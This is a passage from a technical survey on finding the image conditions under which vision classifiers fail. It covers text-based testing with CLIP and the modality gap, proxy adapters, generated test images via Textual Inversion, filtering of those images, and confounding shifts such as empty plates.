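| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 75% | 58% | 40% | 34% |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 44% | 14% | 55% | 55% |

Domino's result on Waterbirds shows that judging a slice by its most typical images is risky. About half of the top ten images belonged to the planted group, but only 5% of the whole slice did. Konforti and colleagues took their validation set from the Waterbirds training images, of which the planted groups each make up about 2.5% on average, so the slice as a whole was not much better than a random sample.

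Their own method, CB-SLICE, scored 78% to 100% on the top ten and 66% to 95% on whole slices. It works only on concept bottleneck models, which predict named features such as "webbed feet" and then use these predictions to choose the class. CB-SLICE can therefore trace an error to the feature the model got wrong, but someone has to supply the features and, usually, label the training images with them. It also sorts only the misclassified images, which by itself should raise its scores because the planted flaws cause many of the errors.

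Planted flaws are also an imperfect ground truth. One of Konforti and colleagues' Waterbirds models classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the background alone was not enough to cause an error. CB-SLICE found a slice of landbirds that the model had wrongly labeled as medium-sized, a feature that belongs to waterbirds 94% of the time in this dataset. A method that described this slice would have found a real weakness but would get little credit in a test scored only on identifying backgrounds.

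## Testing a classifier with text alone

A developer may have no photographs of an important condition, such as gulls in forests. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, test a classifier with sentences instead. Their method, DrML, works on classifiers that take CLIP's image vectors as input. The classifier receives CLIP's vector for a sentence such as "a photo of a gull in a forest" and returns a label.

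The tester lists attributes and combines them into descriptions. For Waterbirds, 200 species and 4 backgrounds make 800 descriptions, and 80 templates, such as "a bad photo of a ...", turn these into 64,000 sentences. For each description, DrML averages the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label over the 80 sentences. The descriptions with the lowest averages are the failure hypotheses. Running the sentences through CLIP takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to generate 64,000 images.

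### Why a classifier can ignore the modality gap

The modality gap between CLIP's image and text vectors could make this fail. For a photograph with vector $x$ and a caption with vector $y$, the gap is

$$g = x-y.$$

All CLIP vectors have length 1. On MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs of everyday scenes, the average length of $g$ is 1.18, which corresponds to an angle of about 72 degrees between the vectors for a photograph and its caption.

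Zhang and colleagues prove that a linear classifier can still treat the two alike under three conditions:

1. The gap $g$ is the same for every matching pair.
2. It is orthogonal to the differences between image vectors, so every image has the same coordinate along $g$.
3. In all other directions, the image vectors average to zero.

The first two conditions let us write every image vector as $x=u+\tau g$, where $u$ is orthogonal to $g$ and $\tau$ is the same number for all images. The classifier multiplies $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$ to get a score for each class. Training brings these scores close to a target $t$, with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. The proof uses targets that average to zero, and since $u$ also averages to zero, the training loss splits into

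$$\mathbb{E}\|Wx-t\|^2+\lambda\|W\|^2=\mathbb{E}\|Wu-t\|^2+\tau^2\|Wg\|^2+\lambda\|W\|^2.$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the weights along $g$. Nonzero weights along $g$ only increase the other two terms, so the best classifier has $Wg=0$. It gives an image and its caption the same scores, because $Wx=W(y+g)=Wy$.

In a two-dimensional example, photographs of waterbirds are at $(1,1)$ and photographs of landbirds are at $(-1,1)$, with the matching sentences at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. The gap is $(0,2)$. With equally many birds of each kind and targets of 1 and −1, the average loss before the penalty is $(w_1-1)^2+w_2^2$, which is smallest at $w=(1,0)$. The sentences then score 1 and −1, like the photographs.

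If the targets are instead 1 for waterbirds and 0 for landbirds, they no longer average to zero, and the best weights without a penalty are $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. The photographs score exactly 1 and 0, but the sentences score 0 and −1, so with a cut-off of one half, the classifier labels every sentence a landbird. This happens because the classifier uses the second coordinate as a constant, which has the opposite sign for text.

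To fix this, DrML subtracts the average image vector from every image's vector during training and the average text vector from every sentence's vector during testing. In the example, the image vectors and the text vectors both become $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. A classifier with a constant term then scores $(1,0)$ as 1 and $(-1,0)$ as 0, whether they came from images or text.

### How well the conditions hold

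For CLIP on MS-COCO, the conditions hold quite well on average. The average gap for each class has a cosine similarity of 0.94 to the overall average gap, and the cosine similarity between the gap and the image differences is 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.06. For single pairs, however, the similarity to the average gap is only 0.70, so about half of the squared length of a typical gap is specific to the pair.

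*Connect, Collapse, Corrupt* (Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy, 2024) models the pair-specific part as random noise added to a constant gap. Training leaves this noise because the loss is already close to zero once each image is clearly closer to its own caption than to the others. Subtracting the averages removes the constant gap but not the noise, so a single sentence is a poor stand-in for a single photograph. An average over many sentences should be more reliable.

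Even small departures from orthogonality can change many predictions. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) found that a single direction accounts for 94.4–99.9% of the squared distance between the average image and text vectors in CLIP and the similar model SigLIP. They shifted the image vectors by a fixed amount along this direction and classified them by the nearest class name. The shift changed 27% of predictions, whereas it would have changed none if the direction were exactly orthogonal to the differences between the class-name vectors. Accuracy fell only from 60.7% to 58.7%, because many of the changes corrected errors. Subtracting the full averages, much as DrML does, raised accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

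Researchers still disagree about why the gap exists. An untrained CLIP puts images and texts in two tight, distant clusters. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) prove that training first shrinks the spread of each cluster along the gap and, under further assumptions, then leaves the gap in place. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists rival explanations, including insufficient training and captions that carry less information than the images. According to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), the field still lacks a mechanistic account.

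Chowers and colleagues also propose a more careful remedy than subtracting averages. They remove the part of the gap that isn't orthogonal to the text vectors, then shift the texts by what remains. In their tests, this made predictions less sensitive to rephrasing without reducing accuracy. It could help keep DrML from turning a description into a failure hypothesis just because of its wording.

### Captions in place of photographs

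Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers to decide which of 80 objects appear in each MS-COCO photograph, then tested them on captions. Macro F1 is the average of each object's F1 score, which combines the share of the model's detections that are correct with the share of actual occurrences it finds.

| Classifier | Macro F1, images | Macro F1, text | Same decision on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, random weights | 4.4% | 4.4% | 86.4% |
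| Linear, trained | 67.9% | 54.3% | 96.4% |
| Linear, averages subtracted | 67.8% | 61.7% | 98.4% |
| Small neural network | 71.6% | 61.4% | 97.9% |
| Small neural network, averages subtracted | 71.3% | 63.6% | 98.1% |

The 96.4% agreement compares with 86.4% for a classifier with random weights. With 80 decisions per photograph, 96.4% still leaves about three disagreements between the predictions for each photograph and its caption. Most of the 80 objects are absent from any one picture, so two sets of predictions can agree often just because both are mostly "no". Macro F1, which does not count correct "no" predictions, drops by almost 14 percentage points.

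Most of the drop comes from switching between images and text rather than from details that captions leave out. A linear classifier trained on captions reaches 66.3% on other captions, so captions contain nearly enough information to match the result on images. Subtracting the averages recovers about half of the loss for the linear classifier.

Text can also make the task too easy. On ImageNet, a linear classifier labelled 70.9% of images correctly but 85.2% of sentences, presumably because each sentence names the class. Error rates on sentences are therefore poor estimates of error rates on photographs, although they might still rank the slices correctly.

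### Predicting which slices fail

Zhang and colleagues tested the ordering on three datasets with known flaws. In Waterbirds, the background is misleading. For FairFace, where the task was to predict gender from face photographs, they made the training set 92.8% White and 0.3% Black. dSpritesV contains coloured triangles and squares, but the classifier saw only orange triangles and green squares in training.

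They compared performance on the sentences for each slice with performance on the real images:

| Text used for each slice | Waterbirds | FairFace | dSpritesV |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list of attributes, scored right or wrong | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| The same list, scored by probability | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| One fluent phrase, scored by probability | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Eighty versions of the phrase | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

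The figures are Pearson correlations, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The final versions also did better than images from an early version of Stable Diffusion. Wording mattered most on FairFace, where turning a list of age, race and gender into "a photo of a ..." raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.70. A developer without test images wouldn't know that the first wording was bad.

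The Waterbirds result may understate how well the text works. The validation set has about 1,200 photographs for 800 combinations of species and background, so many of the image results must rest on one or two photographs, and the resulting noise lowers the correlation.

Zhang and colleagues then merged similar slices and compared the accuracy predicted from text with the accuracy on images:

| Dataset | Slice | Predicted from text | Measured on images |
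|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 32.6% | 32.3% |
| | Landbird on water | 70.3% | 65.2% |
| | Waterbird on water | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| | Landbird on land | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| FairFace | Black | 91.3% | 90.0% |
| | Indian | 92.7% | 94.5% |
| | Asian | 93.1% | 93.8% |
| | White | 94.3% | 96.0% |
| dSpritesV | Green triangle | 16.4% | 6.2% |
| | Orange square | 29.9% | 3.4% |
| | Pink triangle | 50.4% | 98.6% |
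| | Red triangle | 56.5% | 99.5% |

The text predicts the Waterbirds failures well. For waterbirds on land, the text figure is within half a point of the image figure, but this is partly luck, since the image figure appears to come from 133 photographs and has a margin of error of about 8 points. Still, the text clearly separates the two bad groups from the two good ones.

Testing with text wrongly suggests that the classifier fails on pink triangles. It seems to be guessing when given text, but it gets 98.6% of the images right. Zhang and colleagues still count this slice as correctly identified because the classifier never saw a pink triangle in training. That makes failure a reasonable hypothesis, but the image results show that it is wrong. The classifier does even better on images of red triangles, which it also never saw in training.

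The correlation between the text and image figures does not reveal this error. It is about 0.94 across the four dSpritesV slices in the table, because the two real failures also have the lowest text scores. Correlation measures how close the slices fall to a straight line, so it can be high even when the predicted accuracy is wrong by almost 50 points.

No single cut-off on the text score would separate the real failures from the false ones. The classifier does fail on landbirds on water, which score 70%, but not on red triangles, which score only 57%. This may be partly because the text scores appear to be average probabilities. A classifier that gives every pink triangle a 51% chance of being a triangle is right every time, but its average probability is 51%. The text scores are most useful for choosing which images to collect first.

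The experiment also made the search much easier by using the attributes used to build the datasets, so the tester already knew to vary the background of a bird and the colour of a triangle. The results therefore show how well text can score a given list of conditions, but not whether a tester would have thought of the right ones.

### Measuring the influence of an attribute

DrML also estimates how much each attribute changes the prediction, using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit. Let $A$ be the full set of attributes and $p_c(F)$ the average probability of class $c$ for sentences that mention the attributes in $F$. The influence of attribute $a$ is

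$$s_c(a)=\sum_{F\subseteq A\setminus\{a\}}\frac{|F|!\,(|A|-|F|-1)!}{|A|!}\,\bigl[p_c(F\cup\{a\})-p_c(F)\bigr].$$

An attribute's influence is the average change in probability from adding it, when the attributes are added to the sentence in random order. Suppose the probability of "waterbird" is 0.3 for "a photo of a bird", 0.7 with "ocean" added, 0.6 with "gull" added, and 0.9 with both. "Ocean" adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its influence is 0.35.

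On the real classifier, "ocean" had an influence of 0.31 on "waterbird" and "bamboo forest" had −0.19. The background doesn't change the kind of bird, so both influences are flaws. For the shapes, "orange" had an influence of 0.37 on "triangle" and "green" had −0.33, which matches the failures on images. "Pink" had −0.12, so it seems to push the classifier slightly towards "square", but evidently not enough to cause many errors.

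An attribute can raise a gender classifier's error rate without changing its average prediction much, because mistaking more women for men and more men for women can cancel out. Zhang and colleagues found no attribute with much influence on the gender predictions in FairFace, even though the classifier's error rate was 10% for Black faces and 4% for White faces. Measuring the influence on the probability of the correct label would avoid this cancellation.

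### Repairing the classifier with sentences

If sentences can substitute for photographs, training on them should fix failures on photographs. Zhang and colleagues continued training the Waterbirds classifier on sentences about the two groups it classified poorly. Accuracy rose from 32.3% to 55.6% on photographs of waterbirds on land, and from 65.2% to 82.7% on photographs of landbirds on water. Accuracy on the other two groups changed by less than 2 points. This is good evidence that the text vectors carry the relevant information, but the training only partly fixed the classifier, which still misclassified 44% of waterbirds on land.

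More recent work finds smaller gains on ordinary datasets. Kim, Bae and Kim (2025), in *Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation*, trained linear classifiers on CLIP's image vectors and then on descriptions written by GPT-3.5. Descriptions chosen for their expected usefulness raised accuracy on photographs by 0.5 to 3.8 points on all nine datasets, but four other sets of descriptions lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10.

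### Models that don't use CLIP

Most classifiers don't take CLIP vectors as input, so they can't read a sentence. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger*, build a proxy that can. Let $f$ be the target model's feature extractor and $\phi$ its final layer. They train a small network $T$, called an adapter, to turn CLIP's image vector $E_I(x)$ into the target model's features by minimising

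$$\frac1N\sum_x \bigl|f(x)-T(E_I(x))\bigr|.$$

This step requires images but no labels. Afterwards, CLIP's text encoder $E_T$ replaces the image encoder, and the proxy's prediction for a sentence $s$ is $\phi(T(E_T(s)))$. Jiang and colleagues get the conditions by prompting the language model Llama 2 for image descriptions and extracting the keywords.

The proxy uses the target model's own final layer, but the adapter has to reproduce the target's features well enough to keep its mistakes. A proxy that recognised birds better than the target would hide the failures. No adapter can reproduce an error that depends on a detail missing from CLIP's vector. The tester also needs access to the target's features and final layer, so the method doesn't work on models that return only labels.

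In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) give some idea of how many errors depend on the features. They translated a ResNet-18's features into CLIP's space and checked whether CLIP could still classify the image from them. If it could, they attributed the error to the final layer, and otherwise to the feature extractor. The feature extractor accounted for about 40% of ordinary errors. A proxy would automatically reproduce the final layer's faults, but its adapter would have to learn the feature extractor's.

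Jiang and colleagues tested three target models by comparing the proxy's accuracy on text with the target's accuracy on images in each group. These are the average differences in percentage points, with averages subtracted:

| Dataset | Linear adapter | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 40.3 | 6.4 | 11.3 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 29.3 | 21.7 | 3.6 |
| NICO++ (objects in six settings) | 64.8 | 19.9 | 21.2 |

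The adapter that works best on Waterbirds works poorly on CelebA. Someone with only unlabelled images can use them to check whether the proxy imitates the target on images, but not whether it still does so on text. On NICO++, a proxy with two hidden layers was within about 8 points of the target when given images, but more than 20 points away when given sentences.

The failure of the linear adapter is surprising, because *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment* (2023) reports that a linear layer translates features well between very different models. That paper translated the features of general-purpose models into CLIP's space. Jiang and colleagues translated from CLIP's space into models fine-tuned on a few classes, which may be harder. Linear maps into CLIP's space remain in use, for example in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025).

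Jiang and colleagues also report that the conditions they found matched the planted ones almost perfectly on Waterbirds and CelebA, and with a precision of 0.56 on NICO++. But the measure takes the best match among the 36 conditions proposed for each class, so it doesn't penalise false alarms. On NICO++, common words from Wikipedia scored 0.45 to 0.56, about the same as Llama 2's 0.42 to 0.56. The proposals for blond hair included "man" and "beard", which point to the planted flaw, but also "blue" and "grin", which may be noise.

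*TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) uses a linear map from CLIP-like vectors to the target's features to measure how much a class's score would rise if the features moved slightly in the direction of a sentence. This is less demanding than predicting accuracy. If the target's final layer is linear, the result for a given sentence depends only on that layer's weights, so once the map is trained, testing a new sentence requires no images.

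In one test, researchers biased a chest X-ray model by removing from its training data every patient who had atelectasis (a collapsed lung or part of one) but no medical device such as a tube or pacemaker. Of the 50 sentences that most raised the biased model's score for atelectasis, 44 mentioned devices, compared with 13 for a standard model trained on the full data. Someone without a second model for comparison might also have found 13 out of 50 suspicious. Those 13 mentions could reflect a real flaw in the standard model or errors in the map.

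### Failures that text misses

Zhang and colleagues say that texture and an object's orientation are hard to describe in words. Failures caused by poor visibility are probably also hard to find, because the word "fly" is as clear in "a photo of a fly in thick fog" as in any other sentence. The text method should work best when the model has learned a misleading association, such as one between water and waterbirds.

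Negation is another likely weak point. "A gull with no water in sight" contains the word "water", so CLIP may place the sentence near pictures of gulls at sea. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) explains that CLIP can do well in training while treating a caption as an unordered collection of words, so training does little to teach it how the words fit together. Naming what the picture does contain, as in "a gull in a forest", is safer.

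The position of a condition in the sentence also matters. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) reports that CLIP and SigLIP became worse at matching captions to images when up to five copies of "This is a photo." were placed before the caption, even though they added no information. A condition at the end of a long description may therefore have too little effect on the vector, so a real failure could go unnoticed.

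CLIP's own mistakes can also look like failures of the target model in a text-only test. *From What to How* (2025) identifies more than 220 failure cases in CLIP models, including ambiguous words such as "crane" and compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat". CLIP might embed a sentence about a crane beside a river somewhere between the bird and the machine, and a classifier that recognises both well would then appear to fail.

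These problems make text especially unreliable for comparing models. In *LOVM*, Zohar, Huang and colleagues (2023) tried to rank 35 CLIP-like models on 23 datasets using only generated text. On average, the text scores identified about a quarter of the five best models for each dataset, compared with 14% for guessing and 50% for using each model's ImageNet accuracy. Combining text scores with ImageNet accuracy raised the 50% to 54% at best.

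## Making test images that differ only in the tested condition

The description "a photo of a plate in the grass" doesn't specify whether there is food on the plate, but a picture has to show the plate either with food or without it. This difference can determine whether a classifier recognises the plate.

Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, gave this prompt to Stable Diffusion and ran an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on the results. It recognised only 2% of the plates, which makes grass look like a catastrophic weakness. They then generated plates that looked more like ImageNet's own and got a very different answer:

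| Generated images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain prompt, plate in the grass | 2% |
| ImageNet-style plate | 90% |
| ImageNet-style plate in the grass | 75% |
| ImageNet-style plate, empty | 6% |

Plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, while almost all the plates Stable Diffusion generated were empty. Missing food alone brought accuracy down to 6%, so it explains most of the drop that seemed to come from the grass. To confirm this, Vendrow and colleagues photographed real plates with and without food, both on a table and in the grass. This is a good check because the food and the grass vary independently.

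An unintended difference like this is a confounding shift. Let $c$ record whether the plate has food. The error rate under a condition $z$ is then an average over the plates with food and those without:

$$\text{err}(z)=\sum_c P(c\mid z)\,\text{err}(z,c).$$

Comparing two conditions is fair only if the mix $P(c\mid z)$ is the same for both. Here, adding grass also changed the plates from full to empty. Retrieval has the same problem, since a Bing search for plates with utensils also returned almost only empty plates.

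Comparing the plates with plain ones from the same generator, as Wiles and colleagues did with flies, would have shown that the grass did not cause most of the failures, since Stable Diffusion's plain plates are empty too. But it would also have hidden the grass's real effect, because a classifier's accuracy cannot fall by another 15 percentage points when it already fails on nearly every baseline image.

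The safer procedure is to generate a baseline that matches the dataset, change one element of the prompt, check the new images for anything else that changed, and test each of those changes separately. Even then, the diagnosis can be too simple. A plate with blueberries also caused a large drop in accuracy, so the classifier may depend on signs of a meal rather than on food in general. Some of the 15-point drop could still come from food that went missing when the plate moved to the grass, but nobody measured this.

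### Learning a word for each class

A tester who notices that the food is missing can ask for "a plate of pasta in the grass", but differences that nobody has noticed are harder to correct. Vendrow and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion also drew wolves of the wrong subspecies and arch bridges with the wrong kind of columns. They therefore replaced each class name with a made-up word whose meaning was learned from ImageNet's pictures of that class.

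The technique is Textual Inversion, which Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, developed so that people could put their own belongings into generated pictures. A generator's text encoder starts by looking up a vector for each word or part of a word in the prompt. Textual Inversion adds a new word, $S_*$, and learns a vector $v$ for it:

1. Start with the vector of an ordinary word for the object, such as "cat".
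2. Pick one of the example images, compress it as the generator does, and add random noise $\epsilon$.
3. Put the new word into a neutral prompt, such as "A photo of $S_*$", and have the generator predict the noise.
4. Adjust $v$ slightly to make the prediction more accurate, leaving the rest of the generator unchanged.
5. Repeat this thousands of times with different images, prompts and amounts of noise.

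The learned vector is

$$v_*=\arg\min_v\;\mathbb{E}\,\bigl\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\bigl(z_t,\,t,\,c_\theta(y)\bigr)\bigr\|^2,$$

where $z_t$ is the compressed image with noise of level $t$, $c_\theta(y)$ is the encoded prompt containing the new word, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the generator's prediction. A word that describes the picture well makes it easier to tell the picture from the noise, so minimising this error pushes $v$ towards a good description.

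Gal and colleagues used three to five pictures of a single object, while Vendrow and colleagues used the training images of a whole class, so the word for plates has to capture what plates in ImageNet usually look like, including the food on them. They ran 3,000 steps for each of the 1,000 classes and published the words, and the images they made from them, as ImageNet*. Gal and colleagues needed about two hours on two V100 GPUs for 5,000 steps. At that speed, learning all 1,000 words would take about 1,200 hours on the same GPUs, but this only has to be done once per dataset.

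The learned word has to produce images that resemble the class while letting the rest of the prompt change the picture. Gal and colleagues found that the closer the word's vector was to those of ordinary words, the easier it was to place the object in new scenes, but the less of the object the vector captured. Using two or three new words per object didn't improve the likeness and made editing harder. Descriptions written by people did worse on both likeness and editing, perhaps because the generator attends to only part of a long prompt.

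If the learned word matches ImageNet's plates too loosely, the generator produces empty plates again. If it matches them too closely, the images may leave out the grass that the prompt asks for, or include the table on which ImageNet's plates usually stand. Gal and colleagues warn that the method captures the gist of an object better than its precise shape, so it is a doubtful choice for classes that differ mainly in shape. Vendrow and colleagues learned words for models of aircraft, but they show only example pictures and don't measure how often the aircraft model is right.

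A baseline that matches ImageNet also reproduces ImageNet's biases. It can show how grass affects a model's results on typical ImageNet plates, but a developer whose product will be used on images of empty plates should care more about the 6%.

### Filtering the images

Some generated images lack the object or the condition. To remove these, Vendrow and colleagues compared each image's CLIP vector with the vectors of two captions, one for the object ("a photo of a plate") and one for the condition ("a photo in the grass"). They kept only the images that were similar enough to both captions.

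They set the object threshold separately for each class, at the 20th percentile of the similarities for ImageNet's validation photographs of that class. For the condition, they looked at a few generated images at each of several levels of similarity and chose the lowest level at which all of them showed the condition. These are some of the shares of images that passed both filters:

| Condition | Images kept |
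|---|---|
| None (object filter only) | 92.6% |
| In bright sunlight | 89.9% |
| In the grass | 80.3% |
| In the snow | 73.2% |
| At night | 61.1% |
| In the fog | 59.3% |
| In the rain | 48.3% |
| Orange | 41.0% |
| With a person | 29.9% |

The object filter was designed so that a fifth of the real photographs would fail it, but only 7.4% of the plain generated images did. CLIP apparently scores the generated objects as more typical than the real ones, which fits Wiles and colleagues' suspicion that generators produce unusually typical examples.

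Vendrow and colleagues also checked the images with crowd workers. Five workers labelled each grid of 48 images, marking those that showed a given class or condition. They found both the class and the condition more often in the ImageNet* images than in those from Bing. Images retrieved from LAION-5B showed the condition about as often as the ImageNet* images but showed the class less often. Filtering increased how often the ImageNet* images showed the class and the condition.

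However, an image of an empty plate in the grass would pass this check and both CLIP filters, because it shows a plate and grass. None of them tests whether everything else stayed the same. The annotators for *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) did judge this, checking whether an edit to a photograph of a face had changed the person's apparent sex and whether it had preserved the other attributes.

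Filtering can also remove the images most likely to reveal failures. An image of a plate that is small, half hidden or barely visible at night tends to have low similarity to "a photo of a plate" and is also more likely to be misclassified. Suppose 100 valid night-time images include 60 clear ones, on which the classifier errs 10% of the time, and 40 murky ones, on which it errs 50% of the time. The true error rate is 26%. If the filter keeps 50 of the clear images and 10 of the murky ones, the measured rate falls to about 17%.

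The bias is probably worse for conditions that make objects hard to see, such as fog and darkness, than for bright sunlight. The share of images kept doesn't measure this bias, because the filter rejects both bad pictures and good but difficult ones. People could distinguish the two by checking a sample of the rejects. Vendrow and colleagues also left out any class with fewer than five surviving images for a condition, which may remove some of the hardest combinations of class and condition. They dropped the same classes from the baseline, so the comparison is still fair for the remaining classes. A looser filter has the opposite problem, because every image it lets through that doesn't show the intended class can count as a model error.

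CLIP can also misjudge the condition itself. In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) asked five image generators for a picture of a person hitting a drum with sand on it. Only one picture was right, presumably because it showed the sand flying up, but CLIP scored it lowest.

A vision-language model that answers questions about the image is a natural replacement for CLIP. Hayes and colleagues found that such models were more likely to approve a picture, even a wrong one, if they were given the original prompt. "What is the plate standing on?" is therefore a better question than "Is the plate in the grass?", which reveals part of the prompt. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) orders the questions so that a picture with no plate automatically fails every question about the plate. Its best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with a human annotator on 93% of the answers.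 A tester could add "Is there food on the plate?", but only after suspecting that food matters.

### Comparing many classifiers on the same conditions

Vendrow and colleagues used the filtered images to compare a wide range of classifiers under 23 conditions. For each condition, they plotted the models' accuracy on plain images against their accuracy with the condition added, and measured the slope of the best-fitting line. When the slope is steep, models that do better on plain images also do much better under the condition.

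"In the water" and "studio lighting" lowered average accuracy by similar amounts, but the slope for water was steeper. Slopes were generally steepest for backgrounds and shallowest for lighting, with colours and other attributes in between. Switching to a more accurate classifier should therefore help more with unusual backgrounds than with unusual lighting.

### How much of the prompt reaches the picture

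Hayes and colleagues wrote 25 to 30 prompts for each of 27 kinds of mistake and had people judge whether the generators avoided it. These are the success rates for Flux, the best of the five generators, and the older Stable Diffusion XL:

| What the prompt specifies | Flux | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|
| Colours of particular objects | 93% | 40% |
| Foreground and background | 86% | 38% |
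| Spatial relations | 50% | 10% |
| Relative sizes | 43% | 23% |
| Perspective | 33% | 7% |
| Absence of something | 25% | 46% |
| Exact number of objects | 0% | 0% |

The prompts were meant to provoke mistakes, and newer generators do better, so the success rates understate how well a generator would handle a simple test today. The ranking of conditions is more informative. Colours and backgrounds are fairly safe to test, while perspective and size need checking. The low success rates for prompts that ask for something to be absent also matter, because testing a suspected confounder often requires a picture without it. "An empty plate" is therefore probably a safer prompt than "a plate with no food".

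If the generator often leaves out the condition, a real failure looks smaller than it is. Suppose a share $s$ of the images shows the condition and the classifier misclassifies the rest at the baseline rate. The measured gap in error rates is then $s$ times the true gap, so if only a third of the images show the condition, a 30-point gap is measured as 10 points.

Details also disappear when the prompt is a long caption, as in the caption-based searches. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, researchers could identify which model had written a caption 99.7% of the time from the caption itself, but only about half as often from the image generated from it. Some of this loss is harmless, because an image doesn't need to show writing style. But a gap remained after the researchers reduced the captions to keywords (93% for the keywords and 43% for the images), so the images are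 missing content as well. In one example, a caption describing a high-angle view produced a picture at eye level, which could not be used to test how a vision model handles high-angle views.

A simple classifier could still identify the caption's source from the encoded text 94% of the time for the CLIP text encoder and 99.7% for T5, another common encoder. Most of the loss therefore happens later, when the generator turns the encoded text into a picture. The best generator in this comparison was FLUX.1-schnell, which is no longer among the strongest.

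How good current generators are depends heavily on the prompt. Besides Ban and colleagues, two other groups tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, also called Nano Banana Pro. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, used 48 difficult descriptions of real photographs. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, wrote prompts with constraints that must hold exactly, such as a compass needle that points at the setting sun. It came first among the text-to-image models in all three studies, with very different scores:

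| Test | What the score measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DPG-Bench, prompts of about 70 words | Share of requested details present | 97.0% |
| Arena-T2I Hard, prompts of about 430 words | Share of requested details present | 85.5% |
| 48 photograph descriptions | Weighted details, minus penalties for errors | 84.8 out of 100 |
| GenOlympiad | Share of images that meet every requirement | 23.9% |

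A prompt like "a plate in the grass" is much closer to the first row than to the last. Still, if each of five conditions comes out right 97% of the time, independently of the others, only 86% of the images show all five. Gemini 3 Pro Image's most common errors on the photograph descriptions were in the number and positions of objects.

Having a language model rewrite the prompt helps the image generator. GPT-5.6 Sol's rewrites raised GPT-Image-2.5's score on GenOlympiad from 14.9% to 33.0%. In a failure search, however, a rewriter could add different details to the test and baseline prompts, which would confound the comparison.

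More faithful generators don't solve the plate problem by themselves, because an empty plate in the grass is an accurate picture of "a plate in the grass". They let a tester specify more of the scene and expect to get it, but that helps only with the details the tester thinks to specify.

### Editing, pasting and 3D scenes

Starting from a real photograph avoids having to specify the scene. If the photograph shows a full plate on a table, an image editor can replace the table with grass and leave the food where it is. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) uses the term "minimality" for the requirement that only the intended attribute changes.

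Larger edits preserve less of the original photograph. LANCE reuses the photograph's internal maps in some of the generation steps, and Prabhu and colleagues found that the best share of steps depends on the edit. Changes of background or weather need a small share, so these common test conditions are among those that keep the least of the photograph fixed. LANCE tries several settings for each edit and uses CLIP to choose among them.

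Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, check each edit by comparing pixels directly. They outline the object that should change, align the edited picture with the original, and count the pixels that differ inside and outside the outline. An edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside have changed and fewer than 30% of those outside. They retry failed edits once, which fixes about a fifth of them, and discard the rest.

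These limits are loose. If the object covers a tenth of the picture, an edit could pass after changing an area inside the outline equal to just over 1% of the whole picture and an area outside it equal to almost 27%. For a test of backgrounds, the check could instead require the plate and its food to stay the same while the surroundings change.

A tester can cut an object out of one photograph and paste it onto another background, as Sagawa and colleagues did for Waterbirds. This keeps the object's pixels the same, but its edges, shadows and lighting may not match the new scene, and a classifier might react to the mismatch. Vendrow and colleagues describe a variant called D3S that uses the pasted picture to guide Stable Diffusion. This should blend the object in better, but it also lets the generator alter the object.

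A 3D scene gives the most exact control. The tester can turn the object or move a light and render the scene again without changing anything else. The 3DB system can vary pose, lighting, background, texture and nearby objects separately. But someone has to supply a 3D model of every object, and the pictures often don't look like photographs. *GenOlympiad* found a similar trade-off when language models drew pictures by writing code. GPT-6 Astra met every requirement 40.5% of the time, far more often than any image generator, but its pictures were less attractive.

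| Method | What it holds fixed | What it can distort |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Only what the prompt specifies | Anything left to the generator, such as the food |
| Learned class word | The usual look of the class in the dataset | Precise shapes; the usual background may come along too |
| Editing a photograph | Much of one real scene | Details near the edit, and more of the scene when the edit is large |
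| Pasting an object | The object's pixels | Edges, shadows and lighting |
| 3D scene | Everything except the chosen setting | Realism |

The best method depends on the condition. Pasting is good for testing backgrounds, but it can't show the back of a minivan photographed from the front, which a 3D scene can easily do. Learned class words work well for a broad first search because, after the words are learned, testing a new condition takes only a new prompt.

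Important failures are worth testing with two methods that distort different things, because the same side effect is then less likely to explain both results. Ding and colleagues did a limited version of this by repeating their test of Gemini 2.5 Flash with two image editors. Its consistency score was 0.61 with one editor and 0.60 with the other. Changing the language model that extracted the visual details and graded the answers had a larger effect, lowering the scores to 0.53 and 0.54.

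## Detectors, segmentation models and vision-language models

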